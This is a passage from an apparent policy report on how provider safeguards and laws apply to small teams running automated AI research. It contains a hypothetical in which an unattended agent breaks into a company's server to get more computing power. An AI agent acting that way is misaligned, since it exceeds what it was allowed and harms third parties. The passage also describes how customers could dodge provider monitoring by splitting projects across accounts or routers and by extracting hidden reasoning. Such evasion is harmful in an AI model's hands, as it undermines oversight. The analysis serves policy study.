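The safeguard therefore seems to allow research that small teams can afford, even when the aim is to train models more efficiently. It is more likely to affect a company like Mirendil or Recursive, which needs software for large clusters. This fits Anthropic's concern about other developers building very powerful systems, but the safeguard does little to stop someone with one GPU from finding a method that a well-equipped lab then uses.

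### What a provider can tell from a request

An agent loop reveals much more to the provider than an ordinary chat, because it sends code, error messages and experimental results back to the model at every step. The provider can also see how many requests an account makes, when it makes them and how it pays. The Decoder reports that Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a possible violation. These records let Anthropic look for patterns that no single request would show.

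A provider can't see what customers do on their own computers. Suppose an agent asks for a change to the optimizer in a script that trains a 124-million-parameter model. A student might want the change for a speedrun, while a wealthy startup might send an identical request to test an idea before using it on a model a thousand times larger. The provider can tell how large a project is only if the text reveals it, such as through a configuration file for ten thousand chips or code for an accelerator that nobody sells. This may be one reason Anthropic's rule concentrates on infrastructure and chips.

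People who want to hide a project can also divide it. They might ask one provider for the data pipeline and another for the training code, or spread the requests over several accounts. Dividing the work makes it harder, because each agent sees only part of the problem and somebody has to put the parts together. A skilled team could do that more easily than a beginner.

Rare misuse is hard to detect even when nobody is hiding. Suppose that 3 requests in 10,000 really are frontier development, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of them but also flags one in a thousand of the others. Out of a million requests, it would correctly flag 285 and wrongly flag about 1,000. The share of flags that are correct is

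pr / (pr + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of requests that break the rule, r is the share of these that the classifier catches, and f is the share of innocent requests that it flags. Here the answer is only 22 per cent. I﻿n this example, a provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 3 in 10,000 before even half of the flags were right.

### Contracts, and how OpenAI and Google compare

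A provider's terms can prohibit uses that its classifiers would not detect. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit using Claude to develop competing products, and give training AI models as an example. On a strict reading, a student who asks Claude Code to help fine-tune a small open-weight model might be violating them. Anthropic is unlikely to pursue the student, and its system card describes most AI research as unaffected by the Fable safeguard, but the terms still give it grounds to close an account.

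OpenAI and Google have similar clauses. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Google forbids developers who use Gemini to build competing models. Neither company seems to have an equivalent of Fable's filter for AI development. GPT-5.6 Sol worked on Prime Intellect's speedrun for six days, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the better models at post-training other models in PostTrainBench.

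According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI measured this ability by testing GPT-5.6 Sol on a nanoGPT speedrun with one H100 for less than a day. Anthropic has an internal test in which a model optimises training on an ordinary processor. Both tests are much smaller than Prime Intellect's experiment, so a provider that relied on them could underestimate what customers can do with more time and hardware.

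If only one provider restricts AI research, its customers can switch to another provider or an open-weight model. The restriction then slows them down only to the extent that the provider's model is better than the alternatives. Fable 5 had a large lead in the speedrun, which makes Anthropic's rule more effective than the same rule would be at a company with an average model. The lead will shrink unless Anthropic keeps releasing better models under the same rule.

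### Filters, and who can get past them

The filters for biology and hacking cover much more ordinary work than the one for AI development. Anthropic warns on its help page that Fable models are currently unsuitable for professional biology or drug development, because the classifier flags a large share of questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Flagged questions also fall back to Opus 5, while requests for offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8.

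One of Anthropic's experiments helps to explain the caution about biology. The company paired each of six PhD biologists with an expert in using language models, and gave each pair access to Mythos 5 and 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Only three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Outside experts estimated that such a plan would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. The experiment had only six teams, and none had to make its plan work in a laboratory, but the result suggests that the model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge.

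In cybersecurity, Anthropic has tried to separate finding flaws from exploiting them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, says that all users may search source code for vulnerabilities, but requests to build an attack still trigger a fallback. Permitting searches helps a university group audit neglected software. It also helps an attacker find flaws, though the attacker then needs another model, or personal skill, to exploit them.

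Trusted-access programmes relax the filters for people and organisations with a good reason. Anthropic checks applicants first. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers fewer restrictions in biology, and its Cyber Verification Program gives people who defend computer systems fewer restrictions in cybersecurity. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest repairs. Through it, customers can use the stronger model for that purpose only.

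These programmes favour small teams that already have credentials, because a hospital laboratory can show what it does more easily than an amateur can. Anthropic's help page describes no such programme for AI development, so an academic whose work on training infrastructure keeps triggering the classifier can send feedback but has no obvious way to apply for an exemption.

Anthropic is strictest about attempts to extract Fable's reasoning, which it blocks without offering a fallback. The model works through a problem step by step before it answers, but users see only a summary of those steps. The full reasoning would be valuable for distillation because a student model could learn the method as well as the answer. Lambert suspects that providers can't fully prevent extraction without making their models less intelligent. If that is right, blocking these attempts will slow copying but not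 end it. A group that collects only ordinary answers may also look much like any other heavy user.

### Who may have an account

Some rules exclude customers no matter what they ask for. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies controlled by countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. The ban covers any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries, even if it operates elsewhere. Anthropic gave distillation as one of its reasons.

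An update to Anthropic's regional ban took effect on 12 November 2026. The new wording applies the ban to anyone in an unsupported region, organisations headquartered or legally registered there, and organisations controlled or majority-owned by people or companies from there. Anthropic calls the update a clarification, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Russian media reported it as a new ban on employees of Russian companies, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the year before.

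Anthropic can ask for identification when someone connects from an unsupported region. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found that some users lost their accounts after verifying a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. Ownership is harder to check than a passport, particularly when a startup has investors in several countries.

The regional rule is a crude way to reduce the risks from small teams, because it gives a careless hobbyist in London access that it denies to a careful university group in Shanghai. It makes more sense as a way to keep Anthropic's technology from rival companies and governments, which is mostly how Anthropic has explained it.

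Intermediaries make all of these rules harder to enforce. A *router* or *gateway* gives its customers access to many companies' models through one account. The model's provider may see only the router, so it can't tell whether a thousand suspicious requests came from one person or many. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required companies to get its approval before offering this kind of direct access to its models. They must also meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. An app that uses a model only for its own features does not need approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

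This gives the router much of the responsibility for knowing its customers and could make it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to come back under another name. But an app can still disguise its purpose, and the policy's effectiveness depends heavily on how thoroughly OpenAI reviews applicants. Honest small teams often use routers to compare models cheaply, and may now have to identify themselves to one more company.

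Governments can also cut off access with little warning. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after releasing Fable 5 because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The directive required the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic turned both off worldwide and called the order disproportionate. The company presumably had no reliable way to tell which users were American.

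Fable 5 is available again, but while the suspension lasted, it limited small teams far more than Anthropic's filter for AI development did. It applied regardless of how dangerous their projects were. A group in the middle of a long experiment would have had to stop or change models. The suspension also gave researchers outside the United States a strong reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve.

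### What false alarms cost

Even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can interrupt a long agent run. If it wrongly flags one request in a thousand, independently each time, an agent that makes 1,000 requests has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. After 3,000 requests, the chance is 95 per cent. In practice the errors cluster, so most projects will have no false alarms and an occasional one may have dozens. Repeated false alarms are more likely for a researcher who works on pretraining for safety reasons than for someone who builds websites.

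Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, even when Fable has written nothing. These are requests blocked by its classifiers for biology, distillation and frontier development, which it says make the fewest mistakes. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens of input, a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of code and notes would cost up to $1. That is trivial for a startup, but an unattended loop that keeps retrying could use up a noticeable part of a student's budget.

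Fallbacks can make independent evaluations of Fable unreliable, because some of the answers come from Opus. When Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tested Fable 5 before its launch, about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index fell back to Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the figure was about 35 per cent, because the classifiers wrongly flagged ordinary science questions as biology or hacking.

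How an evaluator counts these cases can change the result greatly. Vals AI, another evaluator, gave Fable 5 a score of 93.2 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a wrong answer, the score fell to 55.6 per cent and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Fable 5 must have refused roughly 40 per cent of the questions. Neither score measures the model alone. The first shows what a customer can expect with fallback turned on, and the second shows what a customer can expect without it.

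Providers also adjust their classifiers, so a result from June may not hold in September. Fable 5.1's hacking filter makes fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before that launch, found Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". These corrections help users, but an academic who wants to repeat an old experiment can't restore the old filter, and may not know whether the model or the filter caused a difference in the results.

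Anthropic stores prompts partly to catch misuse, but this has also kept an independent group from testing how capable one of its models is. The ARC Prize Foundation, which measures abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's secret questions for 30 days. If the questions ever reached a training set, the test would lose its value.

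## Which laws reach small developers, and which pass them by?

Anthropic could rewrite its rule on AI research in two days because the rule was its own. Legislatures are slower, and they need a test that will still make sense years later for deciding who must take precautions. Most have chosen a compute threshold. Developers who use more than a set amount of training compute have to assess and report risks, while those who use less have few duties or none. The EU, California and New York all use compute thresholds, at different levels and with different exceptions. A US executive order of June 2026 relies on tests of hacking ability instead.

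### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn a text prompt into images or video. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech doesn't count, however much compute was used to train it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

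Whoever first offers such a model on the EU market under their own name is its provider, even if they are based outside the EU. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are usually exempt from the documentation duties but still need the copyright policy and the summary.

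The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", including open-source ones. Their providers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If it took more than 10^25 operations to train, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and must justify any claim that the model is an exception.

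The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input and output. A startup that used 10^24 operations to match the best models could therefore have the same duties as a frontier lab.

Designation gives the EU more flexibility than California or New York, but the Commission first has to find out that the model exists. The model must also be general-purpose and have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model fine-tuned to find flaws in hospital software probably wouldn't count as general-purpose or as equivalent to the most advanced models, however dangerous it was.

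Most small teams modify models that other people have trained. Under the guidelines, someone who does this becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, and the usual sign is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

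The distillation project described earlier trained a 35-billion-parameter student with about 10^20 operations, less than 1/300 of even the lower of these two thresholds. If Magic's comparison is right, modifying DeepSeek V4 Pro enough to cross the threshold would take about 2.5 × 10^24 operations and cost about $5 million. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little. The European Commission's underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle act against a dangerous modification that used little compute. However, its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and mentions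 only the one-third rule.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release. A separate clause, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes any model that its developer built and uses only for scientific research and development. This clause obviously benefits university groups, but it isn't restricted to universities and sets no limit on compute.

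A company could therefore build an automated AI researcher, use it only for research and argue that the Act doesn't apply. This might appeal to a startup like Recursive, whose most capable system could be worth more for in-house research than as a product. The argument would be risky, because the Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. It is unclear how the Commission would treat a model that only does research if the company then sells the results.

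The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Amendments to the Act this year did not change the 10^25 threshold. The AI Office is at least watching automated research, which it included in a review of technological developments presented in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

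### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a higher threshold and a second test based on revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a *frontier model* as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a *frontier developer*. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

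Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also must not punish safety staff who report such risks.

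Large frontier developers have to do much more. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a frontier model, and regularly report to the state on the risks of using their models internally. That last duty matters for automated research because a lab may use a model in its own research for months before selling it.

The revenue test could exempt some well-funded companies from these extra duties. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a startup could raise $1 billion, spend $200 million of it on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and have only the basic duties. It also couldn't be fined under SB 53 for neglecting those basic duties, because the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

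California's legislators knew they were leaving out smaller developers. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes they made to overcome opposition, such as raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and no longer covering models below the compute threshold. The final law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that California may then need more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

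New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's two tests almost word for word. It differs in some of the details:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident.
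- Large frontier developers have to register with a new state office and pay for its work.
- Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.
- Universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research on AI.

The university exemption will rarely matter, because few academic groups could pay for 10^26 operations. The amended law also no longer mentions distillation, which matters more for small teams. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Now, a startup that copies a frontier model's abilities into a smaller one has no duties under the RAISE Act unless its own model crosses 10^26 operations.

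Both state laws leave some doubt about whether they cover companies that build on someone else's very large model. If a startup spends $50,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the original training might count towards the startup's total. But the laws define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so the better reading is probably that only the startup's own computing counts.

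### Washington's voluntary approach

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is the only one of the four measures that does not depend on training compute. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, federal agencies are to set a classified test of how good models are at hacking. A model that passes a certain level is a "covered frontier model". Its developer can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

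In principle, a tiny company with an exceptional hacking model could reach this level as easily as a frontier lab, but it would have to volunteer for the test, and a reckless developer is unlikely to. The order also rules out using this framework to create any compulsory licence for new models. But ten days later the government was using export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's newest models.

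The federal government may also try to block the state laws. In December 2025 the president told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A bipartisan draft bill from the same month would temporarily override some state AI laws.

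An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Either outcome would make little difference to most small teams, because neither law applies to them.

### How far below the lines a small team works

Fable 5's record run in Prime Intellect's speedrun test is a useful example because it was long by the standards of small teams. It used eight H200s for 8.7 days. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and 40 per cent of that is a reasonable guess at what it achieves in practice:

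8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.7 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 operations.

This is about 1/4,000 of 10^25 and 1/40,000 of 10^26. The table shows how long the same machine would take to reach each threshold and what the computing would cost at $3 per GPU-hour.

| Threshold | What it triggers | Time on eight H200s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU rules for general-purpose models | 1 year | $210,000 |
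| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 100 years | $21 million |
| 10^26 | California and New York laws | 1,000 years | $210 million |

The agent was even further from the thresholds than these comparisons suggest, because the thresholds apply to the compute behind one model, and the agent trained a large number of tiny models and discarded almost all of them. If it trained 1,000, each took about 2.4 × 10^18 operations on average, or about one 40-millionth of 10^26. None of them could do a wide range of tasks, so they weren't general-purpose models. The European Commission also dates a model's life from the start of its main training run, which usually comes after smaller experiments like these.

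Most of the agent's own work involved no training. Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's servers, where it read results, analyzed them and wrote code, and its parameters did not change. Running a finished model adds nothing to its training compute, however long it runs. An agent could therefore spend months on dangerous research without its owner ever having trained a model that any of these laws covers.

### Who has to do what

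The next table shows how the laws apply to five kinds of actor. It leaves out general criminal and civil law, and the AI Act's separate rules for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

| Actor | EU AI Act | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual with a rented GPU | None in practice | None | None |
| University group | None for models used only in research. A general release above 10^23 may require a copyright policy and data summary | None below 10^26. New York exempts academic research at its own universities | None |
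| Startup that rents a model through an API | None as a model provider | None | None |
| Well-funded self-improvement startup | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary above 10^23. Risk duties above 10^25 or if designated | None below 10^26. Above it, basic reports until revenue passes $500 million | Voluntary, if its model is good enough at hacking |
| Frontier lab | All of the above, including risk duties | Safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports for models above 10^26 | Voluntary early access |

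A startup can move between rows quickly. Magic's $0.5 million model took roughly 1.5 × 10^23 operations, just over the lowest European threshold. Mirendil-Base probably also crossed that threshold but stayed below 10^25, since the whole project cost less than half of the $21 million needed for 10^25 operations. If Mirendil offers the model in the EU, whether the rules apply will depend mainly on whether a model trained on code is general enough to count. The Commission treats code as text, so writing programs wouldn't by itself exempt the model.

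Mirendil and Recursive could afford much larger training runs. Recursive's $410 million contract with Amazon would pay for nearly two runs of 10^26 operations at $3 per GPU-hour, though it would leave almost nothing for experiments. These companies are below the higher thresholds mainly because they haven't chosen to train such a large model, and with more efficient training methods they might never need to.

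### Many of the best models are below California's line

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

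If Kaplan counts compute the same way SB 53 does, most of this year's Claude models are not frontier models under that California law. Anthropic is still a large frontier developer, because training one model above the compute threshold is enough. But most of its duties apply only to its frontier models. It must cover them in its safety framework, report on new ones when it releases them, and report incidents that involve them. For other models, SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents but doesn't require it.

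Anthropic already publishes long system cards for its main models, so Kaplan's statement may change little in practice. But it means that Anthropic publishes much of this information by choice, when SB 53 was supposed to require it. The RAISE Act will have the same gap in January. New York's new office can add reporting rules, though, while California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53 before passing it.

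The gap is smaller in Europe. Kaplan didn't say how many of the models were below 10^25, but EU law presumes that a model between the two thresholds has systemic risk unless Anthropic can show otherwise. A model that advanced the frontier also has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, almost by definition, so it belongs in the systemic-risk class however little compute it took. The gap doesn't affect the June order, which depends only on how well a model can hack.

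Outsiders couldn't have known most of this before Kaplan wrote it. California's Department of Technology must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, and evidently no one else could for most Claude models this year.

### Why legislators still count compute

Compute thresholds are attractive because they are simple. Before training starts, a developer can estimate compute from the model's size and the amount of data, and a line at $21 million or $210 million is hard to cross by accident. A test based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but a student who had fine-tuned a small model would need to test it for biology and hacking abilities just to find out whether the law applied. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but uses it because it considers the alternatives worse for now.

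Thresholds also exempt people who have no compliance staff. The thousands who run autoresearch overnight are tuning tiny language models. Requiring them to write a safety framework would probably make many of them give up without making anyone safer. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

The strongest argument for exempting small teams is that the law already covers the models they rent. An individual who asks Fable 5 for help with a virus has no duties under the AI Act, but Anthropic does, and its biology classifier stops the request no matter who sends it. A regulator can watch a few large providers much more easily than a million customers. If the most dangerous research needs the best models, rules for those providers may be enough.

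Kaplan's statement weakens this argument in California and New York, because small teams may mostly be renting models that fall below those states' thresholds. The argument is also weak for open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro took around 7.5 × 10^24 operations by Magic's comparison, just below the threshold for the European presumption of systemic risk. Even if the Commission designated it, DeepSeek couldn't add a filter to copies already downloaded.

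### What compute thresholds miss

A little extra training can change a model a great deal. MLExpert's medal rate on old data-science competitions nearly doubled after training that an academic group might be able to repeat. The state laws count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total, but a modification that uses a thousandth of the original compute raises that total by only a thousandth, even if it doubles what the model can do.

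Running a model for longer or in a better agent loop can matter as much as training it further. Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK took about $100,000 of model calls, and a better agent loop more than tripled GPT-5's success rate at improving on published machine-learning papers. Neither changed the model's training compute, so a threshold based on training compute treats a model the same whether it answers one question or runs as a thousand copies working on a problem for a week.

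Better training methods also make any fixed line less strict over time. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 works out at about 2.5-fold a year over eleven years. At that rate, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a given capability to fall tenfold is

ln 10 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years.

A model that takes 10^26 operations to train this year would take about 10^25 in mid-2029 and 10^24 at the end of 2031, when training it would cost around $2 million at today's prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of this efficiency gain helps only very large training runs, so small teams may benefit more slowly, but Magic's reported fiftyfold gain suggests they could benefit much faster.

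The Commission must update the EU's thresholds when the technology changes. But the EU defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level to rise as they improve. An ability that qualifies a model as a systemic risk today may therefore not do so in 2029, when far more people will be able to build a model that has it, even though the ability will be just as dangerous to anyone who hasn't prepared for it. This approach makes sense for risks that only the best models pose, but less sense for hacking or biological weapons.

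Some risky models aren't general-purpose. Training Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, more than 20 times the lowest European threshold, but the model produces DNA sequences rather than language, so it probably falls outside both the European rules for general-purpose models and the state laws. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

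These laws also regulate models and their developers, but a small team's most important discovery may be a method. So far, the laws' thresholds don't cover a hobbyist whose discovery speeds up frontier AI development. Nobody needed permission to publish Muon, and Magic would have no duties under any of these laws if it gave its recipe to every lab in the world. Regulating the publication of training methods would be a drastic step, and in the United States it could conflict with constitutional protections for free speech.

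### Laws that apply at any size

Criminal law has no compute threshold. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer, whether the intruder uses a frontier model, a small downloaded one or no AI at all. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases involving AI, including those where someone "employs AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a criminal purpose (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The person who used Claude Code to extort 17 organisations broke ordinary criminal laws that don't depend on any AI law.

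Biological weapons are illegal almost everywhere. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans them and requires its members to forbid people in their territory from making them. US law allows a life sentence for developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, and covers attempts. It is also a crime to knowingly possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that has no reasonable peaceful justification, so prosecutors don't always have to prove that someone planned an attack.

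These laws work best against people who intend harm and whom the police can find. They apply much less to legitimate research that turns out to be dangerous. It is generally legal to look for weaknesses in a cipher on your own computer and to publish what you find, even if millions of people depend on the cipher. Academic security research relies on this freedom, which usually also covers a hobbyist who posts an attack online without warning the people affected.

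Accidents are also hard to fit into criminal law. Suppose a student leaves an agent running over the weekend and it breaks into a company's server to get more computing power. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly requires the intruder to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and the student intended only to train a small model. A prosecutor might struggle to prove a crime, particularly if the student had told the agent to stay on its own machine.

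The company could still sue the student for negligence. It would have to show that the student failed to take reasonable care, which would be easier if the permission checks were off and the machine had unrestricted internet access. Few courts have decided how carefully someone must supervise an AI agent, so the result would be hard to predict. Even if the company won, a student could pay for only a tiny part of any serious damage, so the risk of a lawsuit gives the student less reason to be careful than it gives a company with assets to lose.

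## What would oversight of small-scale research require?

Criminal and civil law apply to small teams mostly after something has gone wrong. To prevent harm, a government would have to find risky research earlier or make the harm harder to cause. To compare proposals for doing this, suppose a five-person startup with no revenue rents two machines with eight H100s each. One machine runs research agents built on an open-weight model, and the other trains small models to test the agents' ideas. At $3 per GPU-hour, the startup pays $1,152 a day, or about $420,000 a year. It is looking for cheaper ways to train AI models, but the same equipment could search for flaws in software. The laws written for large AI developers impose no duties on it.

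### Checking who rents models and GPUs

Banks have to confirm who their customers are and watch for suspicious payments. Governments could put a similar duty, usually called "know your customer", on companies that rent out models or GPUs. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. According to VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, the rule could extend to GPU platforms and companies that sell access to models. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it would profit from such rules.

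Only the cloud company's check would affect the startup, because a downloaded model has no service provider to run a check. The cloud company would learn who the founders are and who owns the business, but very little about the research. Power meter readings can suggest whether chips are training a model or running one, and the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants more work on such meters. But the readings can't show whether an agent is improving training code or looking for bugs in hospital software. To find that out, the cloud company would have to read its customers' code, and few businesses would accept that.

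Customer checks would mainly help trace people after an incident and keep known offenders from coming back. Someone determined to avoid the checks could use a front company, a cloud provider in another country or their own hardware. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer worm that academics ran on a downloaded model and a single GPU, so no provider could have cut it off.

Cloud companies would pay for the checks and presumably pass the cost on to customers. A $50 check would be 4 per cent of the startup's bill for a single day, but it would roughly triple the price of a hobbyist's first night on an H100, from $24 to $74. A government could exempt customers who spend less than, say, $10,000 a month. That would spare most hobbyists, but it would also exempt serious research, since Fable 5's record speedrun used only about $5,000 of GPU time.

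Checking everyone who uses a model would intrude more on privacy, as the GUARD Act, a US child-safety bill, illustrates. According to International Business Times UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*, the bill would also require adults who use chatbots for work or study to prove their identity, and it offers no clear way to challenge a mistake.

### Testing what a model can do

A duty could depend on a model's tested abilities instead of its size, as in President Trump's voluntary scheme for models that are good at hacking. This would not settle who has the duty when thousands of people have downloaded the same model. Under a draft statute by Ball, the former White House adviser, anyone who fine-tunes a model counts as the developer of the new version. The startup would be responsible for its own changes, however little compute they took.

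According to the Institute for Progress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would require reports about an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. This trigger suits automated research better than counting operations does. But the startup told its agents to do AI research, so it could argue that nothing they did was unprompted.

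Testing also requires an organization with the capacity to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. CAISI's capacity would limit how effective the requirement was, even with only about five frontier labs to cover.

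The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and has recommended a staff of 184. If all 184 staff did nothing else for 46 weeks a year, they could complete about 300 assessments the size of METR's at Anthropic. Assessing a five-person company would take much less time, but 60,000 people starred autoresearch in its first week. CAISI could not test every small team, so it would have to test the popular open-weight models and hope that modified versions do not behave too differently.

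Penalties designed for large companies also work badly for small ones. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a bill that would fine providers of frontier models at least $100,000 a day for refusing the National Security Agency access for testing. Four days of fines would use up the startup's annual GPU budget.

### Reviewing risky projects

Regulators could also target specific kinds of research, regardless of who does the work or what hardware they use. Ball's draft partly does this by defining "frontier AI research and development" as an activity. Biology offers a precedent, since many universities have committees that review hazardous experiments before they begin. A similar committee for AI might ask the startup what its agents are trying to achieve, how it isolates them and whom it would tell about a dangerous result.

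This might be the most useful proposal for a careless but honest team. A hobbyist whose agent finds a flaw in a cipher would know whom to call before posting it online. But the review would do little about people who hide their work, and even an honest application describes only the plan. An agent can run 96 experiments in a night, so a committee could approve the loop and its limits but not each experiment. Somebody would also have to distinguish risky research from ordinary research, which Anthropic found difficult even for its own filter.

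Oversight would burden researchers mainly by delaying their work. A month's wait is a nuisance for a university group but could put a startup that is running out of money out of business. Reviewers would also need to understand the work, and people who do can earn far more at a frontier lab.

### Rules for whole companies

A law can regulate a company's conduct as a whole instead of each model that exceeds a threshold. This suits automated research because agents may train thousands of tiny models and keep none of them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines the two approaches. It would cover developers that build models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Every six months, these developers would have to publish a report on the risks of all the models they offer to the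 public, plus any substantially riskier ones they use internally. Automated research is one of the four risks the reports would cover.

The framework would not cover the best-funded startups or the five-person startup. Mirendil would have to spend nearly all its funding in one year to reach $1 billion, and its published model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to build a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

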